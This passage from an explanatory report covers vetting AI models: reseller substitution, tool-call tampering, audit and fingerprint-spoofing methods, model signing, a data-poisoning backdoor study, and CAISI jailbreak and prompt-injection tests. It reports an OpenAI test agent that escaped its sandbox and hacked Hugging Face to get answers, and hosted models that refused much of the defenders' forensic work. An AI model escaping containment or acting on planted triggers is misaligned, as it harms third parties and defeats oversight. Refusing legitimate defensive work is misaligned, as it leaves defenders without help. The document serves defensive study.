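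Wu and colleagues do not call any of this proof of substitution, because a reseller can also lower a model's score by adding instructions, reducing its reasoning or reusing stored answers. In an early trial, removing one instruction about when to refuse raised Claude Opus 5's score from 6 to 20 correct answers out of 40. One flagged reseller added a coding tool's instructions to every request, which might explain its whole deficit.

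Five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. In one case the official count was 36 and the reseller's was 4,416. Either a long hidden instruction or false accounting would produce this difference. The researchers could check account balances at only one of the five resellers, and it charged for the extra tokens.

### Resellers that tamper with the answer

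A reseller can pass a request to the right model and then change the reply. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the reseller decrypts each request before forwarding it and can read and edit both the request and the reply.

Altered replies are most dangerous for AI agents, which act on the replies they receive. To have the agent run a command or use another program, the model sends a structured instruction called a tool call. If a reseller alters the tool call, the agent may run the reseller's command instead of the model's.

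In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid API resellers from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities for malicious behaviour. One paid and eight free services inserted malicious code. Two services attacked only when certain conditions were met, which would help them pass a simple inspection. The researchers planted credentials for Amazon's cloud, and 17 services tried them. One service took cryptocurrency from a wallet whose key the researchers had deliberately exposed.

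About 2% of the services inserted code. That share is small, but the risk is serious for a company whose agents send every request through the same reseller. The measurement covered cheap and free services of uncertain origin, so it is weak evidence about established companies.

A reseller can cause this kind of harm without being malicious, because it may forward requests through other intermediaries or leaked keys, and the customer can't see the chain. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured decoy services to see who would use them. The decoys handled two billion tokens of traffic and exposed 99 credentials across 440 sessions of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was running without asking for its user's approval, so an attacker in the researchers' position could have made it run commands immediately.

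Wu and colleagues found no malicious additions in 3,332 replies from their resellers. This doesn't contradict the other result, because they asked only for simple code and set-up instructions. Their requests included no working tools or credentials to steal, so an attack that waits for a valuable target would not have appeared. Four resellers did return tool calls, 30 in all, when the request had explicitly forbidden them. The calls were to a harmless dummy tool, and none appeared in the second round. Whatever the cause, the agent's own software should check every tool call against the operator's rules before running it, because it can't rely on the reseller to follow them.

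### Comparing the answers

Asking a model to identify itself is a nearly worthless way for an operator to check which model is answering. A hidden instruction can make the model give another name. Cai and colleagues found that, even without such an instruction, models usually identify their family and developer correctly but correctly state details such as their size less than 5% of the time.

It is better to compare many answers with those of the real model. Model equality testing does this statistically. The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the official service and to the reseller, and measures how similar the answers are. If S is the average similarity between two answers, the difference between the services is

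D = S(official, official) + S(reseller, reseller) − 2 × S(official, reseller)

One way to measure similarity is to count the positions at which two answers have the same token. Suppose two official answers agree at 30 positions on average, two reseller answers also agree at 30, and an official answer agrees with a reseller answer at 22. Then D = 30 + 30 − 2 × 22 = 16. If both services ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about 30 and D would be close to 0.

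To decide whether a D of 16 could be due to chance, the auditor pools the official and reseller answers, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates D, perhaps a thousand times. If fewer than 5% of the recalculated values are 16 or higher, the auditor concludes that the services differ.

The test needs trustworthy official answers produced with the same settings. It works poorly when the substitute is a compressed version of the same model, because the answers are nearly the same. In Cai and colleagues' experiments with smaller models, it detected compression less than 20% of the time. It can also raise false alarms, because honest providers run the same model with different software. In one check by Cai and colleagues, with randomness turned off, answers from hosted services never exactly matched answers from the researchers' own copies of the same models.

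A classifier trained on examples of each model's writing has a similar limitation. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers told different model families apart about 98% of the time and larger from smaller models in one family about 80% of the time. When they tried to tell compressed models from the originals, the classifiers did no better than guessing.

Ordinary benchmarks don't help much to detect a compressed model either. The original Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge, and a compressed version scored 77.8%. A dishonest reseller can also recognise questions from a public benchmark and send only those to the real model.

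Substituting the model for only some requests makes every comparison harder. If a reseller replaces a share r of the answers, the expected loss of accuracy is

r × (accuracy of the real model − accuracy of the substitute)

If the real model scores 98% and a substitute scores 58%, replacing every answer lowers the score by 40 points, but replacing a tenth of them lowers it by only 4. On 125 answers, a 4-point drop means five fewer correct answers.

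Wu and colleagues simulated this by mixing official answers with those of cheaper models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced 25% of the answers from either GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, their test flagged every simulation. When GPT-6 Luna replaced 25% of GPT-6 Astra's answers, the test flagged only 4% of simulations, and at 50% it flagged 78%. Luna is far cheaper than Astra, so a reseller could make a good profit from a mixture that usually passes. These detection rates are probably optimistic, because the researchers chose the questions using answers from the same cheaper models.

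### Token probabilities and fingerprints

When generating text, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a few services return the highest of these probabilities along with the text. The probabilities depend closely on the model's parameters, so they can reveal even compression or a small change of version.

To check a model by its token probabilities, an auditor needs a trusted copy to compare against, which rules out most closed models. The provider also has to report the probabilities. In March 2025, according to Cai and colleagues, Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock didn't report any, and Together.ai reported only one per token. Differences in hardware and software also shift the probabilities slightly, so the auditor has to allow for small mismatches. Cai and colleagues still consider this the strongest method that relies on software alone.

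A fingerprint test such as LLMmap needs only text and a library of known models. It can suggest which model is answering, whereas an equality test can show only that two services differ. But a fingerprint test can't identify a model outside its library, and in the Gemini 2.5 Flash case it passed services whose medical answers were far worse than the official ones.

A provider can also train a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's fingerprint. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) showed that this can work without making the weaker model noticeably worse at ordinary tasks. Success varied a lot between tests and was usually lower when the two models came from different families. The experiments used only small open-weight models, so nobody yet knows how well the method would work for a reseller pretending to offer a leading closed model.

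Zhang, Li and Wang also argue mathematically that such spoofing has limits. Under their assumptions, a small model with a light adjustment can't match a larger one on every possible input. But it only has to match on the kind of question the auditor asks, and auditors usually ask a small number of similar questions. An operator can make imitation harder by using varied questions from its own work, keeping them private and replacing them regularly. Imitation remains possible because the provider sees every question the operator sends.

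### Attested hardware

Attested hardware offers evidence of a model's identity that doesn't depend on its answers. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner can't alter undetected. The processor measures the software and model files it loads and signs the result with a key from the manufacturer. A customer who checks the signature and compares the measurement with a published value can confirm which code and model are running. This would give customers of a hosted model the equivalent of a cryptographic hash, which they otherwise can't compute.

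Protection appears to slow the model only modestly. Cai and colleagues ran Llama 3 8B on one Nvidia H100 processor with and without it. Protection cut total output by 15% with one request at a time and by 3% with 64 requests at once, which is closer to commercial use. The first word of the answer took 9% to 16% longer to arrive.

The larger obstacle is that the provider has to take part, and a reseller that profits from substitution has no reason to. The provider needs suitable hardware, software that outsiders can inspect and a published measurement for each model. The customer also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer.

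Attestation also covers only the machine that provides it, so a reseller can still change a reply after it leaves the protected hardware running the model. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) presents AEGIS, a system that puts the intermediary on attested hardware so that a customer can check its code before sending any text. In the paper's experiments, AEGIS blocked all four types of attack by a malicious intermediary with little loss of speed. Attesting the intermediary shows that it forwarded the request faithfully, but does not show which model the next company ran, so the customer needs evidence from both companies to cover the whole path.

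| Method | What the auditor needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model its name | Nothing else | Hidden instructions; models don't know their own details |
| Equality testing | Many official answers with the same settings | Compressed models, partial substitution, honest differences in software |
| Test questions | Questions that cheaper models get wrong | Closely related models, partial substitution, added instructions |
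| Token probabilities | Reported probabilities and a trusted copy of the model | Most closed models; providers that don't report them |
| Fingerprints | A library of known models | Unknown models, imitation, the right model run badly |
| Attested hardware | The provider's cooperation and published measurements | Any part of the path without attestation |

Most customers of closed models can only use the text-based methods, which detect crude substitution well but often miss careful substitution. These methods also require comparison with the official service, and people often turn to resellers because they don't have access to it.

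### Naming the provider as well as the model

If an allowlist contains only model names, a reseller that can substitute models decides which model handles an approved request. The operator's vetting results no longer apply, and the log is unreliable because it records the approved name even if a different model ran.

Each entry should therefore specify the model and version, along with a provider and address set by the operator. Some gateways, such as Vercel's, have separate lists for models and providers, which can permit more than the operator intended. If an operator has vetted model A from provider P and model B from provider Q, the lists {A, B} and {P, Q} also permit A from Q and B from P, which the operator hasn't vetted. A list of pairs permits only the two vetted combinations. DataRobot's rules can distinguish between these combinations.

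Naming the provider limits whom the operator has to trust, though it doesn't prove which model runs. A model's developer or a large cloud company has a contract, a legal identity and a reputation to lose, while most of the shadow API sellers had none that a customer could check. An operator who uses a reseller should ask which companies it forwards requests to, and should treat a refusal to answer as a reason to go elsewhere.

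Approved services also need to be rechecked. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend repeating a few identity checks every day or every few thousand requests, and no longer using a service that fails any stage of a fuller audit. Many flags changed between Wu and colleagues' two rounds, so an operator would be wise to repeat a failed check with fresh official answers before accusing anyone. Continuous testing may use up much of the money an operator saves by using a cheap reseller.

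Operators who can't buy from the official provider and don't need the strongest closed models can download an open-weight model from its developer and run it on their own machines, where no reseller can substitute a different model.

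## How a model is vetted before approval and what the tests miss

An operator that downloads a model directly from its developer avoids the reseller, but still has to check the download before adding the model to its list. The operator needs to establish whether the files are really the publisher's, what the publisher built the model from, and whether the model behaves acceptably. Cryptography can more or less settle whether the files are the publisher's. Information about what the model was built from comes mostly from the publisher, and tests can only sample the model's behaviour.

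### Hashes and signatures

An open-weight model usually comes as a folder containing the weights, a configuration file, a prompt template and a tokenizer. An operator can compute a cryptographic hash of each file and compare it with the value the publisher gives. Changing even one parameter changes the hash, so an abliterated copy of Qwen3.8-27B fails the comparison even if it has the original's name. The smaller files need the same check because a hash of the weights alone wouldn't detect a wrong template, like the one that garbled Gemma's instructions in Fafuła's first run.

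An intruder who can replace the files on a download page can probably also replace the hashes listed beside them. Signing is meant to solve this problem. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a signing format from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group. The publisher's software hashes every file, lists the hashes in a single manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key that only the publisher holds. The operator's software recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest, and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered a file or the manifest since the signing.

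The operator's allowlist rule also has to name the publisher whose signature it requires, because anyone can sign a tampered model under their own name and the signature will be valid. The format accepts several kinds of key, including ones that publishers issue to themselves, so the operator may also need a trustworthy way to get the publisher's public key.

A valid signature shows who published a model's files and that nobody has changed them since, but not that the publisher's training data was clean or that the files are free of malware. Google (2023) accepted that signing "cannot answer every question" users have about a model, and proposed adding SLSA, a specification for recording how software was built.

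Signing also helps only if publishers do it. According to the security company HiddenLayer, NVIDIA's model catalogue has begun to adopt the format. If a publisher hasn't signed a model, the operator can record the hashes of the files it first downloads. Those hashes will reveal any later change, but they can't show that the first download was genuine.

### Repository names that change hands

Many programs skip these checks and fetch a model from Hugging Face by its name, which combines the publisher's account name with the model's title. Saraf and Balassiano found in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025) that when an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register the account name. The new owner can then publish different files under the old model's full name, and programs that request that name will receive them.

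If the original publisher deleted its account, programs that use the model stop working until someone takes the name, and the programs' owners may notice. If the publisher first transferred the model to another account, as might happen when one company buys another, Hugging Face redirects the old name to the new one. The programs keep working, so their owners have no reason to update the name. If a stranger then registers the old account name and publishes a model under the old title, the redirect ends and the programs load the stranger's files with no visible interruption.

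Saraf and Balassiano found abandoned names in the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. In a demonstration on each service, they took over one name, then deployed the catalogue's model and gained access to the machine running it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names anyone could claim, sometimes only as a default setting. After they reported the problem in February 2025, Google began scanning daily for models whose publishers have gone and blocking their deployment. The researchers still considered the risk unresolved when they published in September 2025.

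An operator who allows a model from a cloud company's catalogue by name may be relying on a Hugging Face name that the cloud company doesn't control. Saraf and Balassiano recommend pinning each model to a specific commit, an identifier for one saved state of the repository. An impostor's repository won't contain that commit, so the download should fail instead of fetching the wrong files. For sensitive work, they advise keeping a scanned and verified copy in the operator's own storage. They also suggest searching code for model names, including in comments and default values, and reviewing them like any other outside software.

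### What the model was built from

Even genuine files from a known publisher may contain another developer's model that has been trained further. A model's provenance is the record of its maker, base model, data and later changes. It matters to an operator because the model can inherit licence terms, legal restrictions and known faults from its base model.

Most of what customers know about a model's provenance comes from its model card, a short document in which the publisher describes the model. Publishers decide how much to include. NVIDIA's card for *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has fields for how the developer collected and labelled its training data, and both are marked as undisclosed.

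An AI bill of materials is a more structured record that lists a model's components, such as its base model, datasets and software, in a form that other programs can check. If someone discovers a fault in a base model, an operator could use these records to find every model on the allowlist that descends from it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry project called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), deals with making such records tamper-proof. Maruseac and colleagues wrote in June 2025 that they were working with the coalition to add training data sources, model versions and hardware to signed records. A signature would show who made the statements in a record, but a publisher can still sign an incomplete one.

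In March 2026, Anysphere, the company behind the coding program Cursor, announced a new coding model without naming the model it was built on. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* (2026) credits the new model's quality to "our first continued pretraining run", meaning further training of an existing model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) identifies the existing model as Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model with 1.04 trillion parameters. The company chose Kimi after comparing candidates on coding knowledge, on keeping track of a program's state, and on how well they predicted Cursor's own code. Rush's post on Cursor's site, *A technical report on Composer 2*, also names Kimi and thanks its developers.

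According to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving Kimi out of the first post "a miss", and Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial arrangement. Cursor named the base at launch when it released the next version, in Cursor's *Composer 2.5 is now live!*

There is no sign in these statements that Cursor broke Moonshot's terms. But an operator who approved Composer 2 from the launch post alone would have had no base model to record, and might well have assumed that Cursor built the whole model itself. It is sensible to ask the supplier in writing which base model it used, and to require someone's explicit acceptance if the answer is "undisclosed".

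The US House Homeland Security Committee and another House committee examined Anysphere's use of Chinese models in a joint report in November 2026. They warned that companies can adapt a model, rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. The report's 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials and a standard for model sourcing (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

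A finished model can behave differently from the base model it was built on. Cursor built Composer by training Kimi on a large amount of data, mostly code, and then using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its better attempts. That second stage updated all of the model's parameters. Safety results for an unmodified Kimi model can help an operator decide what to test in Composer, but they can't replace those tests.

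### Testing for a shared origin

When a publisher doesn't disclose the base model, statistics can sometimes reveal it. The order of units within a layer of a neural network is arbitrary, since moving a unit along with its connections doesn't change the model's answers. There is therefore no reason to expect two models trained separately from random starting points to have similar units in the same positions, but a fine-tuned copy inherits the order of its base model's units and normally keeps it.

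To test whether two models share an origin, an auditor measures how similar their weights are at matching positions. The auditor then shuffles the units of one model at random and measures again, perhaps 999 times. If the models are unrelated, the real order is as likely as any shuffled one to give the highest similarity, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring higher than all 999. If it does, the models almost certainly share an ancestor, though the result doesn't show which came first.

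The test requires the weights of both models, so customers of Composer 2 can't run it, because Cursor provides that model only as a service. A publisher can also try to hide a model's origin by reordering its units, and the auditor then has to match the units before comparing them. The test also won't detect distillation, which is training a new model on another model's answers, because the new model inherits the other's behaviour but not its weights. For hosted models, an auditor can try to recognise the family from the model's answers, as LLMmap does, but heavy retraining probably makes that less reliable.

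### What official evaluations measured

Few operators could test a large model as thoroughly as a government institute can. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has published several evaluations of Chinese models. In 2025 it found that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November 2025 it judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release.

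CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives a fuller account of its methods. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI thought it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The assessment also includes scores for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, public science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
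| SWE-Bench Verified, public software repairs | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench, private software tasks | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| CTF-Archive, hard security puzzles | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 |

On the public software test, GLM-5.2 is less than 6 points behind GPT-5.5, but on PortBench, CAISI's private test, it is 36 points behind. Models may have seen public test questions in training, which would raise their scores. PortBench also sets a different task, translating whole programs into another language, so leaked questions may explain only part of the difference. One reason Cursor gives for building its own test is that some leading models could reproduce SWE-Bench answers from memory. An operator should give more weight to private examples of its own work than to published scores.

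The safety results depended even more on the test. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 clearly malicious cyberattack requests, and the model refused most of them, even with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (wording designed to defeat refusals). But it never refused in ten longer tasks, where it worked as an agent to build exploits for known software faults. These tasks allowed up to 300 turns each and had no openly malicious framing. An operator who tested only single requests could easily conclude that the model declines to help with attacks.

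CAISI also tested whether an outsider could hijack an agent running on GLM-5.2. The agent worked in a simulated office, and evaluators planted malicious instructions in its emails, calendar entries and documents. They tried four malicious tasks in each of these three places, using the best of 31 public attacks for each combination. None of the attacks succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to develop new attacks for one of the tasks, and GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. Because anyone can put an instruction in a letter, this is probably the most useful part of the assessment for an operator who wants a model to read customers' letters.

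In the safety tests, CAISI ran the American models with their developers' extra filters on, as the public gets them, and the open-weight models with no added filters, as someone hosting them might, so the results aren't fully comparable. Adding filters to GLM-5.2 might narrow the gap, but anyone who hosts the model can also remove its refusals altogether. CAISI didn't test edited copies and describes its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

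CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, using a version compressed to 8-bit numbers because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to users. It checked its set-up for errors by reproducing two of Z.ai's published scores. CAISI warns that tests through Z.ai's or another company's service might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

Later in 2026, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly tested Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model outperformed GLM-5.2 on offensive cyber tasks and that its safeguards blocked none of this work. According to TechInformed, the institutes also gave Kimi K3 initial access to a deliberately vulnerable simulated network and asked it to carry out a 32-step attack, which it completed in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the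 true rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

### How much a clean result shows

An operator's own tests have the same difficulty with small numbers. Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests and the tests are a random sample of them. The chance of seeing no failures in n tests is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a rough upper limit on the failure rate:

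p ≈ 3 / n

After 30 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 10%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 tests without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. These figures hold only if real requests resemble the test requests, so they don't cover failures triggered only by something the tester never thought to include.

Tests before approval can miss a backdoor. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until a request contains a trigger, such as a particular name, and then does something its user didn't ask for. If one request in 10,000 contains the trigger, a thousand random test requests have only about a 10% chance of including it. A million live requests would include it about a hundred times. An attacker can also choose a trigger that no ordinary request contains and use it later.

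### Triggers that clean data makes stronger

Developers can also look for backdoors by screening the training data, and might test a suspicious dataset by training a small model on it alone. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) shows how this test can fail. In the paper's experiments, poisoned data had almost no effect by itself but created a backdoor when mixed with clean data.

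Researchers told the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The resulting 5,000 examples contained only numbers. When the researchers trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B on these examples, it never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. A model trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

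This is probably because the poisoned examples all share two features, the task of continuing a list and the name Michael. Training on them alone can't separate the two, and it tends to link German with the task, the more prominent feature. Ordinary test questions don't involve lists of numbers, so no German appears. The clean examples contain the same task without the German influence, so the name becomes the better predictor of German.

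Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple model. L is the share of the trait that appears when a test question includes the trigger, n_p is the number of poisoned examples and n_c is the number of clean ones. The value q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger, respectively.

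L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

With the researchers' values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples gives 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or 76%. If the clean data is unrelated, q is 0 and L stays at 3%. The researchers chose a and c for illustration, so the closeness of 76% to the measured 72% isn't strong evidence for the formula. The formula also can't explain why enough poisoned examples sometimes worked without any clean data.

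The effect also occurred with a harmful trait, though more weakly. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant gaming the way its work was graded, under a standing instruction to do so. When they then asked unrelated questions under that instruction, 6.7% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before the training. The figure rose to 15.7% when four-fifths of the training data was clean. Under an ordinary instruction it remained at 4.5%, so an evaluator who used only that instruction would have seen nothing unusual.

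These experiments used small models and poison that the researchers designed themselves. They didn't test pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, but Clarke and colleagues cite work by Souly and colleagues on models with up to 13 billion parameters. That work found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor, regardless of the amount of clean data. An operator who downloads a finished model has no practical way to rule out the presence of 250 poisoned documents in its training data.

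The results give some help to an operator who fine-tunes its own model. When the researchers removed the names from the German experiment, the backdoor disappeared. They suggest removing or standardising anything that marks an example's source, such as a template or tag, before mixing datasets, though they haven't tested this as a defence. The operator should also test the model trained on the full mixture instead of relying on tests of each dataset, and should include questions that imitate the training examples. In the grading experiment, an instruction that resembled the trigger produced misaligned answers about 10% of the time, twice the untrained model's rate, so a tester may not need the exact wording. But in the German experiment, names other than Michael produced no German, so a close match won't always reveal a backdoor.

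### One approval from start to finish

Suppose the customer complaints team asks to use GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers to summarise letters. In its request, the team describes the task and the data involved, and explains why no model already on the list will do. The legal department checks the licence, the privacy rules and any restrictions on the developer or its country of origin.

An engineer downloads the 8-bit version from the publisher's repository to an isolated machine and scans it for malware. The engineer records the commit and the hash of every file, checks the publisher's signature if there is one, and copies the files to internal storage, the only place programs will load the model from. The engineer also notes the stated base model and which training details the publisher hasn't disclosed.

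The reviewers read CAISI's assessment, which tested a self-hosted copy of the same 8-bit version, and then run their own tests with the settings the team will use. They might test it on 300 old letters with the personal details removed, including some that are abusive and some with planted instructions. If the model mishandles none of the 300, its failure rate on similar letters is probably below 1%. They also check whether the summaries are good, since no government evaluation measures that.

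| Field | Entry in this example |
|---|---|
| Model and version | GLM-5.2, 8-bit version, with its commit and file hashes |
| Provider and endpoint | The company's own servers, at one internal address |
| Provenance | Published by Z.ai; list of undisclosed items attached |
| Evidence | CAISI's July 2026 assessment; the company's own tests, with date, settings and results |
| Permitted use | Summaries of complaints, which a member of staff reads before acting |
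| Excluded uses | Agents, writing code, and any router or fallback chain |
| Owner | The head of the complaints team, by name |
| Expiry | Six months after approval |

Excluding those uses limits the damage from faults that the tests missed. If the model has a hidden trigger, a bad summary will reach a person who has the original letter, whereas an agent might act on a bad instruction at once. The administrator then adds the model and its internal address to the gateway as a single entry, available only to the complaints team's key.

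From this evidence, the person who signs the approval can certify that the company is running particular files and that the model did acceptably on particular tests, but not that the model is safe in general or free of backdoors. If the record states these limits, a colleague who later wants the model for something else can see that the approval doesn't cover that use.

Several events should reopen the approval before it expires. A new version is a different model and needs the full set of checks. So does a fine-tuned copy, even if the operator fine-tuned it on data that looked harmless. A quantised (compressed) copy needs at least the behaviour tests again, because CAISI's check of the 8-bit version's mathematics and science scores doesn't show that another compression leaves refusals intact. If the team moves the model to an outside host, it can no longer use the recorded hashes to verify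 what is running, and the letters go to another company.

An operator should also review a model again when its use changes, as GLM-5.2's different behaviour in single questions and agent tasks suggests. It should do the same when a hosted product's base model changes, and should require suppliers to announce such changes. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Cursor may drop Chinese models, and Cursor has said that it is training a much larger model from scratch. A future version of Composer could therefore have a different origin but keep the same name.

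The expiry date covers changes that nobody reports, including attacks developed after the reviewers ran their tests. It works only if the gateway removes the entry when the date passes. The owner should get a warning a few weeks earlier, because otherwise the first sign that the approval has expired will be a complaints system that stops working.

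## What a narrow list costs: the Hugging Face investigation and unapproved use at work

Careful vetting keeps a list short, so the list will sometimes lack a model that someone urgently needs. In July 2026, security staff at Hugging Face were investigating a break-in, and the commercial models they tried first refused much of the work.

### The break-in and the refusals

The intruder was an AI agent that OpenAI was testing. According to OpenAI (2026), a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research prototype, was taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. OpenAI had reduced the models' refusals for the test and left off the filters it uses in its public service. The models escaped the isolated test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers, and broke into its systems to get them.

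The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. An automated system that uses language models to sort security alerts had flagged the intrusion. Staff then had to reconstruct what the agent did from a log of more than 17,000 events, separate real damage from decoys, and find the credentials the agent had touched.

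Hugging Face's team first tried leading commercial models, but the analysis required submitting large volumes of real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". The team switched to GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, which it ran on its own machines. Using AI agents to analyse the log, the team completed in hours work that would usually take days.

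The analysis mattered because the agent had disguised its traffic. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the IT company noze's summary of the later technical report, says that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that staff recovered after decoding the traffic. A company that stopped at the simple search might have left many stolen credentials in use.

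Local hosting also meant that the attacker's data and the credentials in the logs never left Hugging Face. A hosted model that agreed to do the work would still have received them.

GLM-5.2 contributed to the forensic review after staff had contained the intrusion, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026). Some headlines instead credited the model with fighting off the attack. Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't specify how long a delay the refusals caused.

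Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many other defenders were also meeting high refusal rates across the leading models. Some of these refusals were deliberate. On 30 June, less than two weeks before the attack, Anthropic said it had set its filters to trigger on some requests "that we know are likely benign", as quoted by The Stack.

GLM-5.2 is not an uncensored model, so the case gives an operator no reason to approve a model whose refusals somebody has removed. In CAISI's tests, it refused most openly malicious requests, though none of the longer agent tasks. Z.ai released it under the permissive MIT licence, as Forkast notes. Hugging Face used a compressed copy made by NVIDIA, so an approval tied to the hashes of Z.ai's files would not have covered that copy.

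Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't mention an allowlist, and the company's staff could evidently switch models when they needed to. If a gateway had permitted only the hosted models that refused, the team would have had to get another model vetted during the incident or bypass the gateway.

### Open models or vetted exceptions

Andrew Ng, founder of the education company DeepLearning.AI, sees the incident as a case for open-weight models in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026). He points out that a closed model carried out the attack and other closed models refused to help investigate it, so investigators used an open one. Ng accepts refusals for some requests, such as clearly criminal ones, but would emphasize responsible use more than making the tool itself safe. He also accuses closed-model companies of exaggerating the dangers of open models to win rules that hold back competitors. Clem Delangue,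 Hugging Face's chief executive, likewise called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", in a statement that OpenAI published.

Ng's point about the attack is weaker than his point about the defence. The attacking models had reduced refusals and no production filters, so the attack is poor evidence about the closed models the public uses. If anything, it supports having those safeguards. The evidence about defence is more direct, because the model that staff could run themselves did work that the hosted models refused.

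Hugging Face drew a narrower lesson than Ng, although it would benefit from wider use of open models. It advises defenders to have a capable model that can run on their own machines "vetted and ready before an incident", and says this is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. In *When Frontier Models Say No*, DeGrazia also recommends keeping a local model available, but she advises against using only local models because the leading commercial ones are usually better. That warning runs somewhat against her own interest, since she teaches a course on local models for forensic work.

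The facts better support the narrower lesson. Hugging Face's investigators needed one capable model for one kind of work, and an operator can allow that without letting every employee call any model. But Ng is right that this exception depends on somebody publishing a capable open-weight model. The case is good evidence for keeping such models available to organisations, though it doesn't show much about how freely their staff should choose among them.

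### What closed-model providers offer defenders

Closed-model companies propose instead to relax their safeguards for defenders whose identity and work they have checked. In *The Defender's Window*, OpenAI's president, Brockman, explains that the company began releasing its cyber capabilities only to trusted defenders so they would have an advantage over attackers. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme after the break-in.

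In August, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) set out two tiers of access. Daybreak Blue removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol for work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse less often.

OpenAI measured how often each option completed requests about advanced techniques, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its filters on and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue, while GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests because the model itself still refused. The requests were closer to carrying out an attack than log analysis is, so the 2.0% doesn't show that Daybreak Blue would have failed for Hugging Face. A security team should test it on logs from its own past attacks before relying on it.

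A newer model, described in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, followed on 5 November. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026) reports that only a few approved customers could use it at first. OpenAI has also announced a pilot that gives an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders training and access to Daybreak.

Anthropic has moved in the same direction. In August, it announced in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that Enterprise customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code and suggest fixes, but could not prompt the model directly. In October, it revised its *Cyber Verification Program*, which now has three tiers of access with fewer blocks. Outside the programme, Anthropic's filters may still interrupt malware analysis.

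Anthropic aims to respond to applications within seven business days. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about four and a half days, so a company that applied when it discovered a similar attack could easily still be waiting for an answer when the attack ended. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw an approval, and a firm that investigates break-ins for clients needs a separate approval for that service.

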